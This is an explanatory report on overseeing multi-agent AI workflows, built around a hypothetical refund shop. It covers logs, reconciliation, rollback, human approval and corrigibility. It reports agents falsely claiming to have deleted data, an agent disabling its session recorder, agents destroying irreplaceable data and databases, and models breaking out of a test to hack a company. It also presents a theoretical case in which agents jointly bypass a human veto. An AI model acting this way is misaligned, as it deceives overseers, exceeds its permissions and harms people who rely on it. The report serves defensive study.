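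A manager facing hundreds of blocked refunds might give the refund agent a permanent exemption, which would leave the rule protecting nothing. The tests measured refusals but not how staff responded to them, so the size of this risk is unknown. Sandhu warned in 1990 that people would get round inflexible controls to get their work done.

He proposed planning for exceptions. A supervisor can stand in for an absent clerk and prepare a voucher, but cannot then approve the same voucher. The shop could likewise let a manager release a refund on one order without affecting the next. It should also measure how often each rule's refusals are correct, as Reddy and colleagues did, and remove a rule whose refusals are correct only 5% of the time before staff learn to ignore the other rules.

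Dropping the rules about combinations of actions would be a poor way to reduce refusals. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested rules for agents' tools in 20 scenarios, some with a single action and others with actions that were dangerous only together. The full set of rules gave the right answer every time. Accuracy fell substantially without the rules about combinations and about tools that did more than declared.

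### Separation that exists only on paper

Separation of duties depends on the parties being really separate. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents "can, by routing through each other." Jing's own experiment did not test agents that worked together to defeat the system.

If the shop's records agent and refund agent use the same login, the payment code can't identify which of them changed the date, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on who acted. Separate logins fix this, but an orchestrator that writes both agents' instructions could still direct both the date change and the refund. Two agents with the same model and instructions are also likely to accept the same false information, for the same reasons that a reviewer from the same model family is less useful.

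Telling an agent to seek approval doesn't create a separate party to grant it either. Jing instructed three recent models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and reports that they permitted 78.1% of such operations. He counted a request for approval as permission because he assumed that an unattended agent would grant its own request. This is a strict measure, since asking a real person would have been the correct behavior, but the assumption is reasonable for a workflow in which only another agent can answer.

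A rule in the payment code avoids much of this problem, since it compares dates and amounts and gives the same answer whichever agent makes the request. Its reliability still depends on who can change the code. Sandhu thought that when programs instead of clerks prepare, approve and issue cheques, the company should keep three separate programs and make sure that no programmer can modify all of them. Some of his contemporaries thought a single program could do all three jobs, as long as its programmer did not also use it. In the shop, a developer who can change the date procedure, the refund rule and the payment code can single-handedly undo the separation, and so can a coding agent that uses the developer's login.

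## Tracing a bad outcome and reversing it

Even well-designed payment code will let some wrong refunds through, so the shop has to notice them, work out which actions led to them and reverse what it can.

### Reports of work that was never done

Reading agents' reports is the easiest way to check what they did, but the reports can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a group chat, file storage and command-line access.

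A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset the mail program on its own machine and said the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the online mailbox. In another case, Ash told a researcher that it had deleted the record of his name. It had removed the name from its memory files, but the whole conversation was still in its context. Another agent, Mira, promised to stop carrying out one researcher's file requests and called this a lesson learned. Shapira and colleagues found no such rule in its memory files, so it may well have agreed to the next request.

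These cases show how a false report can cause further mistakes. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent that misreports its work creates "a false record of system state", which people and other agents may then rely on. If the shop's refund agent reported a payment as complete when the bank had rejected it, the orchestrator would tell the customer that her money was on its way. The cases don't show how often agents misreport their work, because they are single cases from an experiment designed to provoke failures, and the set-up didn't follow the agent software's security advice.

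Even accurate reports can be insufficient, as those about the lamp were.

### Comparing payments, orders and outside evidence

Accountants don't rely on reports alone. They use *reconciliation*, which means regularly comparing records of the same events from separate sources and investigating every difference. People could check a sample of orders instead, but a program can compare all of them every night:

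1. The program takes each refund from the bank's statement and finds the order it belongs to.
2. It adds up the refunds on each order and compares the sum with the total on the order and the price paid.
3. It counts the days between delivery and the refund request, using the courier's own record and the date on the customer's message.
4. It lists every order with a discrepancy for a person to examine.

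| Case | What the order shows | What the outside record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle refunded twice | $120 returned | Two payments of $120 at the bank |
| Lamp refunded late | Delivered 28 March, 23 days before the request | Courier's delivery on 1 March, 50 days before the request |
| Order closed a day after payment | Refund paid, order closed | Payment rejected by the bank |

A discrepancy doesn't prove that the order is wrong. The error may be in the courier's record, for example if the courier first left the lamp at the wrong house. Other discrepancies disappear on their own, such as when the bank takes two days to list a payment, so the program should allow for normal delays.

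The comparison works only if the two records are independent. If the shop copies the courier's dates into a table that the records agent can edit, the reconciliation program may compare an edited date with itself. The comparison also fails if the program and the agent make the same mistake. If the program read the courier's dates with the day first, as the records agent did, all the wrong dates would match.

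How often the comparison runs determines how much damage a fault can do before anyone notices. If a fault causes 20 wrong $100 refunds a day, a nightly comparison limits the loss to about $2,000, while a weekly one could let it reach $14,000. Waiting is worse if agents copy earlier decisions, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating.

Reconciliation is worthwhile even if the payment code checks the courier's record once before paying each refund, because reconciliation can check the refund again after the courier corrects a mistake.

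### What the log must hold

Reconciliation can reveal that the lamp's refund was late according to the courier, but not how the shop came to pay it. To find that out, the shop needs the delivery date's *provenance*, the record of who set a value, when, and on what evidence. For every action, the log should hold:

- **The agent's identity**, as an account number that never changes. In one of the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent obeyed an outsider who was using its owner's name, so a name is not enough.
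- **Who delegated the task**, including the customer's message that started it.
- **The time, and the value before and after the change.**
- **The evidence the agent relied on**, with a link to the log entry that set each value it read.
- **A case number** shared by every agent that works on the same customer's problem.

With these details, the log of the lamp might look like this. All three entries have the same case number.

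| Entry | Agent | Who delegated the task | Change | What the agent relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 April, 10:02) | Refund agent | Orchestrator, after a return request | None, refund refused | Delivery on 1 March, from the courier's feed |
| 2 (20 April, 10:40) | Records agent | Orchestrator, after a complaint | Delivery date: 1 March → 28 March | The customer's complaint |
| 3 (20 April, 10:41) | Refund agent | Automatic notice of a changed order | Total returned: $0 → $120 | Delivery on 28 March, from entry 2 |

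An investigator can start with the payment in entry 3 and follow its link to entry 2, which shows that the records agent replaced the courier's date based only on a complaint. She can then use the case number to find entry 1, which records that the shop had already refused the same request. Without that number, the complaint and the return could look like unrelated jobs, because the orchestrator assigned them separately.

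The log should keep a copy of the evidence, because the content behind a link can change. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, an agent named Ash kept a link to an online document that contained its rules and that an outsider could edit. The outsider added new rules, and Ash obeyed them about half the time. A log with only the link would lead to the current rules, which might differ from the ones Ash had followed.

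*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) proposes recording more, including the agent's reasoning, the alternatives it considered and a way to reverse each step. The reasoning may help explain why an agent changed a date, but it deserves the same caution as the agent's other reports.

The program that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and no agent should be able to alter the log. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit all their memory files and instructions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stopped the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still counted its task as solved.

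### How well AI can find the agent and the step

Reading a log of thousands of entries takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether AI can find the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The AI has to identify the *decisive error* and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

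Identifying the agent and step that caused a failure is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes for each one, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best AI results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

One of the best recent results comes from Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*. Their system works in three stages:

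1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. For the likeliest of these links, it judges whether the agent used the information properly. The agent may have introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole run again with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be one that the second stage did not flag.

In their example, a program correctly finds that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the information back to the program would not reveal the error, because the program was right. BLADE also looks for agents that accept unverified information, as the records agent did with the complaint.

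The table shows BLADE's accuracy on 1,228 failed runs. In some, the agents made the mistake themselves, and in others, researchers had planted it.

| System that failed | Source of the mistake | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, a team designed by people | Agents | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Teams assembled by a program | Agents | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
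| DyLAN, in which agents debate | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT, in which agents work in sequence | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The two results for Magentic-One suggest that planted mistakes can be much easier to find than real ones, although the tasks also differed. The planted mistakes come from a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the labels more reliable, but it can leave clues to which step was planted. Guo and colleagues noticed that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's notes, so they removed the notes before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found clues in this benchmark and warns that a high score may come from spotting them. The 31.0% for real mistakes is therefore probably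 a better guide to what the shop could expect.

That is still a big improvement on 2025, when the best method found 8.8% of the decisive steps in the Magentic-One failures. Most of the gain seems to come from better models. The model behind BLADE found 24.1% when it just read each log and named a step, and BLADE's extra stages added seven points. The decisive step is still harder to identify than the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a marked gap between step and agent accuracy for every method tested on the original benchmark.

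Long runs are hard to trace even with a single agent. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs, many of them dozens of steps long. The best model found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. Reading only the end of the log is a poor shortcut, because 84.1% of failed runs in these two areas ended on a step that looked correct. Newer models may do better, and a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task already beat all six.

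An investigator could use such a model to decide where to start reading, but shouldn't rely on its answer to assign blame. BLADE at least is cheap to try, at about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs.

Who&When also covers only systems in which one agent acts at a time, so it leaves out some of the failures that matter most here. The two agents that refunded the kettle worked at the same time. Stopping either payment would have prevented the loss, so it makes little sense to ask which agent caused it. The cause was order software that let both pay. For the lamp, the question has an answer if the parcel arrived on 1 March, but an investigator with a good log could find it by following just one link.

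### Snapshots and compensating actions

Once the shop knows what went wrong, it can reverse it in two ways. The first is to restore a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole system at one moment. Suppose the shop takes a snapshot at midnight and discovers at 5 p.m. that the records agent has been entering wrong dates since 9 a.m. Restoring the snapshot removes the wrong dates, but also every correct change made since midnight.

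Restoring the shop's records to their midnight state can even cause new overpayments, because it doesn't change the bank's records. If a customer received a $120 refund at noon, her order will again show $0 refunded, and the refund agent could pay her a second time.

A *compensating action* is a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, such as a charge that reverses a refund. It leaves all other work in place. Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such actions in *Sagas* (1987), for jobs that take too long to keep every record locked until the end. Chang and Geng summarise the method. A job consists of steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which either takes effect completely or does nothing. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system cancels the earlier steps in reverse order:

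*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For example, a travel system might try to book a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train is full, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The result can differ from the starting point, since the airline may charge a cancellation fee.

Each step takes effect immediately, so other agents can act on it before the system cancels it. A shop can easily run into this problem when it reverses a refund.

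### A refund that led to a credit and an email

A customer paid $200 for a bookcase and asked for money back because two shelves were scratched. Her request came too late for a refund, but the records agent changed the recorded delivery date after she complained, and the refund agent paid her $120. The goodwill agent saw the refund and added a $15 store credit, and the orchestrator emailed her about both. That night, reconciliation found the edited date, and a delivery photo confirmed the courier's original date.

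| Step | What the agents did | Compensating action | What it may not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed the delivery date | Change it back | |
| 2 | Refunded $120 | Charge the customer $120 | Money that the shop cannot collect |
| 3 | Added a $15 credit | Cancel the credit | Any part she has already spent |
| 4 | Emailed her about the money | Send a correction | She has already read the first email |

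A strict saga would cancel these steps in reverse order. That makes sense for the credit, because if the refund were cancelled first, the goodwill agent might find an unhappy customer with no refund and give her another credit. But the correction email should be sent last. If the shop sent it first and the charge then failed, the customer would have received two wrong emails.

The shop also has to decide which steps depended on the refund. Chang and Geng represent these dependencies as a graph, with a condition attached to each arrow between steps. If the goodwill agent gave a credit because of the refund, the credit must be reversed, but it can stay if the agent gave it because the shop took a week to answer. The system can tell these cases apart only if the log contains the agent's reason.

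Compensating actions can also go wrong. Suppose the connection breaks just after the shop charges the $120. An agent that sees no confirmation may try again and charge her $240 in total. Each charge therefore needs its own number, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat.

If the customer has spent $10 of the credit, the shop can cancel only $5. It may also need her permission to charge her card. With $120 at stake and a customer who may have done nothing wrong, the shop might prefer to correct the date, accept the loss and fix the rule.

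### SagaLLM and Planarian

Chang and Geng built SagaLLM to bring sagas to AI agents. In March 2025, they compared it with four models on four planning problems. In one, a family had to cook and collect relatives in time for a 6 p.m. dinner, and then the father's flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and scheduled dinner for 6:30. In another, an accident tripled travel times while friends were on their way to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan had one of them leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

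The airport mistake matters for reversals because an agent that loses track of which steps it has completed can't cancel the right ones. SagaLLM keeps completed steps in a permanent log outside the agent's context. The evidence that this works is thin, though. Chang and Geng give no success rates and reversed no real bookings. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also report that OpenAI's o1 found a plan that got everyone there on time.

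Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, provide better measurements of a system that combines snapshots with compensating actions. Planarian uses snapshots for the agent's own machine and compensating actions for outside services:

1. To save a *statepoint*, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and briefly freezes the agent's machine. It saves the files and running programs, copying only what has changed, and notes how many requests the agent has sent to outside services.
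2. Before a request changes a database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows. It also notes any rows that the request adds.
3. To return to a statepoint, it cancels the later database changes in reverse order and then restores the machine.
4. It tells the agent what has been restored and what happened on the earlier attempt, so that the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake.

The tests replayed recorded work with and without Planarian, which added about 1% to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks. Full snapshots added 20%. On 16 software-building tasks, Planarian added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full snapshots. On 50 database tasks that also involved compensating actions, it added 3%. Returning to earlier points can also improve an agent's work. An agent playing the game *Mario* scored 15 times as high when it could do so.

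Given these results, speed is not a good reason to leave out a way to undo actions, at least for a single agent. The shop is a harder case because Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data. Suppose only the refund agent runs on Planarian. It raises the total on the bookcase order from $0 to $120, and the goodwill agent then raises it to $135. If the refund agent undoes its change, Planarian restores the old value of $0 and erases the record of the credit, which is another lost update. A compensating action that subtracted $120 would correctly leave $15.

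CoAgent also works out in advance how to undo each change. It was built for several agents working on the same records, but it too treats payments as final.

### What no agent can take back

Neither approach can recover something if no copy exists. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent erased the live database of a company called PocketOS along with its backup, a loss that Qu and colleagues mention. A company should therefore keep at least one copy that its agents can't reach with any login they hold or might find.

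Agents can also destroy data while completing a task successfully. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. In all, they found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

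That is a small number across about 2,500 runs, and Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. But at that rate, if the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 80 a day would look irreversible.

Planarian deals with this by refusing any request to an outside service that it can't make reversible. The shop couldn't adopt that rule for everything, since it has to send emails and pay refunds. It could instead delay the steps that it can't undo. An email can wait in the outbox for an hour, and a deleted order can stay hidden for 30 days before the system erases it. The shop could also hold large refunds until after the nightly reconciliation, so that it could cancel a wrong one. The customer would get her money a day later, which seems reasonable for a $2,000 refund but not for a $15 credit.

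### Who may undo whose work

An agent that can reverse any action can prevent any other agent from achieving its goal. The refund agent and the records agent kept reversing each other's changes to an order's status using only ordinary permissions. If both could restore earlier versions of the order, each reversal of the status could also erase a customer's new address.

Planarian lets a person, the program that runs the agent, or the agent itself go back to a statepoint. This is reasonable for an agent that experiments on its own machine. For shared records, it seems safer to let an agent undo its own step only if no other agent's step depends on it, which the links in the log would show. The records agent could then correct a date it had mistyped a minute earlier, but it couldn't change the lamp's date back by itself after the refund agent had used it.

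When other steps depend on the action, the agent could pause the case and ask for a decision. A pause stops further payments and erases nothing. An agent could still misuse it, because pausing a refund forever is in effect refusing it. Every pause therefore needs a time limit, after which the case goes to a person.

The shop could also forbid agents to reverse a reversal. That would end a loop after one round, but the agent that made the first reversal would get its way even when it was wrong. A person would therefore have to hear objections. Every reversal should have its own log entry, and restoring a snapshot should never roll back the log. Otherwise, an agent could erase the evidence of its own mistake by restoring an earlier snapshot.

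It also matters whether the person asking for a reversal has the authority to request it. Ash destroyed its owner's mail set-up, without the owner's knowledge or consent, because a researcher who did not own the agent wanted to take back an email. The shop's customers will also ask its agents to cancel charges and restore refunds. The agents should give these requests no more weight than the complaint that changed the lamp's delivery date should have had.

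## Which decisions should stay with people

The shop's payment code sends a case to a person when two delivery dates don't match, and a paused reversal goes to a person when its time limit runs out. The agents would save little work if people also had to check everything else, so the shop has to choose which decisions people check.

### Approval, live supervision and sampled review

Approval is a human checkpoint in the strict sense, because the workflow stops before an action until a person accepts it. Live supervision lets the agents keep working while a person watches and can stop them. Sampled review means that a person examines a selection of finished cases. The table applies each method to failures the shop has already had.

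| Failure | Approval of each payment | Live supervision | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle refunded twice | Catches it if the clerk sees earlier payments | Too slow | Catches it if the order is in the sample and the reviewer checks the bank |
| Order status changed back and forth | Misses it, because no payment is involved | Catches it, with an alert for repeated reversals | Catches it late |
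| Lamp refunded late | Catches it only if the request shows that the date changed | Probably misses it | Catches it if the lamp is in the sample and the reviewer checks the courier's record |
| Dates misread on several hundred orders | Misses most, because each refund looks normal | May notice a jump in refunds | Probably catches it, because there are many bad cases |
| Agents agree to close orders early | Misses it | Misses it, because nothing looks wrong | Catches it only by comparing orders with the bank |

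The second payment for the kettle came 15 seconds after the first, too soon for anyone watching a screen to react. The status loop ran for days, which gives a supervisor plenty of time to step in. Approval beforehand therefore suits actions that are quick and hard to reverse, while live supervision suits problems that continue or grow.

### When an approval is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Approval pays when

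*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong and a review takes a clerk two minutes, which costs $1. The smallest refund worth checking is then $1 / (0.02 × *d*), where *d* is the share of the loss from wrong refunds that review prevents.

| Share of wrong refunds the clerk catches | Smallest refund worth checking |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 |
| 17% | $294 |
| 13.6% | $368 |
| 5% | $1,000 |

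The last three rates are the shares of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked early in a session, overall, and after fifty or more prompts. A payments clerk checking refunds may do better than testers checking commands. But if clerks tire in a similar way, sending them more small refunds also makes them worse at checking the large ones.

*L* should include only money that the shop can't get back. The cost of a review should include its harm to honest customers. If the clerk refuses 1% of correct refunds and each refusal costs the shop $20 in complaints, that adds about 20 cents to the cost of each review.

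### How well people review

Reid and colleagues describe several ways heavy workloads weaken review. People develop *automation bias*, trusting the machine's output too much and no longer forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

Many users skip approval altogether. Experienced Claude Code users did so in more than 40% of sessions. In practice, the choice may therefore be between a few well-chosen approvals and none.

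The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very fast answers may mean that people are approving actions without checking them. But if 2% of refunds are wrong, a perfect clerk will approve 98% of them, and so will a clerk who rejects 2% at random. Similarly, the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove that they were careless, and the planted commands are much better evidence.

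Reid and colleagues recommend the same kind of test, in which a company slips known errors into the approval queue and counts how many its reviewers catch. If the shop planted 40 wrong refunds and its clerk caught 10, her detection rate would be 25%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 14% to 40%. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

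The clerk's decision also depends on what the request shows. IMDA advises short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. It describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language and can ask for fresh approval if a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. In the lamp case, the clerk would probably approve a request that reads "Refund $120, 23 days after delivery". The clerk would have a reason to look further if the request also showed that the shop had refused the same refund 39 minutes earlier and that an agent had since changed the date.

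### Harm made of harmless-looking steps

If reviewers see only one step at a time, better reviewers can't fix the approval process. Neither the lamp's new date nor the refund that followed was clearly wrong in itself, so even a reviewer who catches every wrong step would approve both.

Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and spread them across several agents, and monitoring the tasks separately did not stop it.

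The same problem arises with limits on payments. Suppose the shop requires approval for any payment over $100, and a customer claims $90 on each of five orders. Nobody has to approve anything, although she receives $450. In general, a limit of *T* on each payment allows *n* payments to reach a total of *n* × *T*. The cap on each order doesn't help, because every refund is below the price she paid. The shop needs limits on several totals:

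- **Per customer.** If a person must approve any payment that takes a customer's refunds and credits above $300 in 90 days, the fourth $90 refund will wait for approval, because it would bring her total to $360.
- **Per case.** One complaint may lead to a refund, a credit and a free replacement from different agents, perhaps on different orders. The limit should count all of them together.
- **Per cause.** The misread dates could lead to 300 wrong refunds of $80 for 300 different customers, or $24,000 in all, without reaching any customer's limit. If the shop allows only $1,000 a day in refunds that depend on an edited date, the thirteenth one will wait for a person, and the loss that day will be $960.

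A limit per customer will send loyal customers to review more often, because they buy more and so return more. The shop could reduce this by setting the limit as a share of each customer's spending.

### What a 2% sample finds

Suppose 50 of the shop's cases are bad and a reviewer examines a random 2% of all cases. Each bad case has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

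1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad case she sees. If she recognises only half of them, each bad case has a 99% chance of going undetected.

| Number of bad cases | Chance of finding one if she recognises all | Chance if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

Sampling works well for detecting common faults but does little to repair the damage. On average, a 2% sample contains only one of the 50 bad cases, and the shop has to find the other 49 through its log. Detection can also take days. If a fault produces 50 bad refunds a day, the chance of having found at least one reaches 95% after three days, by which time the shop has paid 150 of them.

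The shop can do much better by sampling orders where it expects trouble. If all 50 bad refunds are among 100 orders with edited dates, checking five of those orders at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one bad refund. But checking only edited orders will miss unexpected faults in other orders, so the reviewer should still spend some time on random cases.

### Agents that would each wait for approval, but not together

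Live supervision works only if the agents stop when told to. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction, for example by letting a person veto its actions or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are each corrigible on their own can form a group that isn't.

They start from an earlier model of one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how much good the action would do, but the person knows, so waiting is useful. The person sometimes makes mistakes, though, and approves an action of value *u* with probability

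*e*^(*u*/*β*) / (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

where a larger *β* means a more erratic person. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues show that it will wait exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*). It waits, in other words, if it is uncertain enough and trusts the person's judgement enough.

The two-agent example is set in an advertising department. Each agent can launch one campaign, and a marketing manager can veto both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, an agent should wait whenever the expected value is 0.5 or less, so each would wait if it were alone. But if both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

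The table shows what each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it does better to launch too. After that, neither agent gains by changing its choice. Both campaigns run without approval, and both agents expect a worse result than if both had waited. This happens because waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

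Waiting still works with any number of agents if the effects of their actions add up. In the shop, the effects of a refund for a kettle and a credit for an unrelated late parcel add up, but those of a refund and a credit for the same kettle don't, because both count towards one cap. The risk therefore comes from agents that share a cap or a budget.

This is a theoretical result about agents that choose at the same moment and can't communicate. It proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. The margins in the example are also tiny, and real agents don't calculate expected values that precisely. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already modelled agents that can always ask a person for supervision. It sets out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and the person's rationality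 to remain corrigible.

Some evidence suggests that real agents can weaken one another's restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Anderson, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. The group's influence is uncertain, though, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker safeguards, and the agents may have been misbehaving before they found each other.

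### What a stop command needs

In the advertising example, the agents can launch a campaign despite the manager's veto. Removing that option solves the problem, whatever the agents expect of each other. The shop's stop command should therefore block payments and revoke the agents' logins instead of sending them a message to stop.

A stop command should also reach every agent at once. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence systems during a crisis. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and neither system gains by acting alone. But if one system expects the other to act, its payoff is 3 for acting and only 2 for waiting. Stopping both systems at once removes that reason to act.

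Agents started by an orchestrator can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down the orchestrator also shut down all of these agents, that agents switch off after a time limit in any case, and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

An abrupt stop can also do damage. If it comes after the bank receives a $120 payment but just before it is recorded on the order, an agent may pay again after the restart. The shop should block new payments, let those already at the bank finish, and run its reconciliation before restarting anything.

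A stop button is also of little use unless someone notices that it is needed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.

### What the EU, Singapore and Australia ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

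These duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The listed systems are in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, so Article 14 would probably cover agents that decide who gets a loan but not an ordinary refund workflow.

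| Document | Legal force | Human oversight | Several agents acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Not mentioned |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with audits of the reviewers | Covered as a source of risk, with a few controls |
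| Australian industry department's report | None | Workload limits, planted errors and authority to stop agents | The main subject |

If a company treats every agent as a separate system, it could satisfy Article 14 for each one and still pay for the lamp. It would come closer to the article's purpose if it treated the whole chain as one system and made sure that a person could follow and stop all of it.

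Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations. IMDA's updated version includes a conflict much like the shop's, in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks those above a certain amount. For groups of agents, it recommends structured messages and limits on shared memory. Its advice on approval is mostly about single actions, so a company could follow it and still miss harm that builds up over several steps.

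The Australian report, which Reid and colleagues wrote for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers interacting agents most thoroughly. It prescribes no particular controls and makes no policy recommendations. It groups systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several under an agreement, or no common authority. The refund shop seems to belong in the first and simplest group, but according to the report, this changes as soon as a customer requests a refund through her own agent, which the shop can't inspect or switch off.

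### Smaller swarms or a better environment

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people rises with the control they hand over. A more specific proposal is to outlaw large swarms of agents. Anderson gives reasons to fear swarms, though he doesn't call for a ban. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Such goals may then spread within the swarm, and attempts to remove swarms will tend to leave the most persistent ones. The evidence so far is mixed, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so only to get the answers to their test.

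Larger groups are also harder to understand, because five agents form 10 pairs that could interfere with each other, while 80 form 3,160. But the kettle and lamp failures each needed only two agents, so a ban on large swarms would have prevented neither. A company might also get round a legal limit by splitting a swarm into groups just below it that all change the same database. A cap on numbers therefore seems more useful as a company's own precaution than as the main legal safeguard.

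Others object that people can't keep up with agents. This is a convincing argument against reviewing every action, but a much weaker one against reviewing 50 selected cases a day. If the shop's agents took 10,000 actions a day and each review took two minutes, the shop would need about 48 clerks working seven hours each to review them all. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread faster than people can intervene.

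Another approach is to change the environment that the agents share. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), an essay written with Harry Law, describes 100 imaginary fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home a catch. Next time, fewer boats may turn back, because the 90 weren't rewarded for doing so. Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in training each agent.

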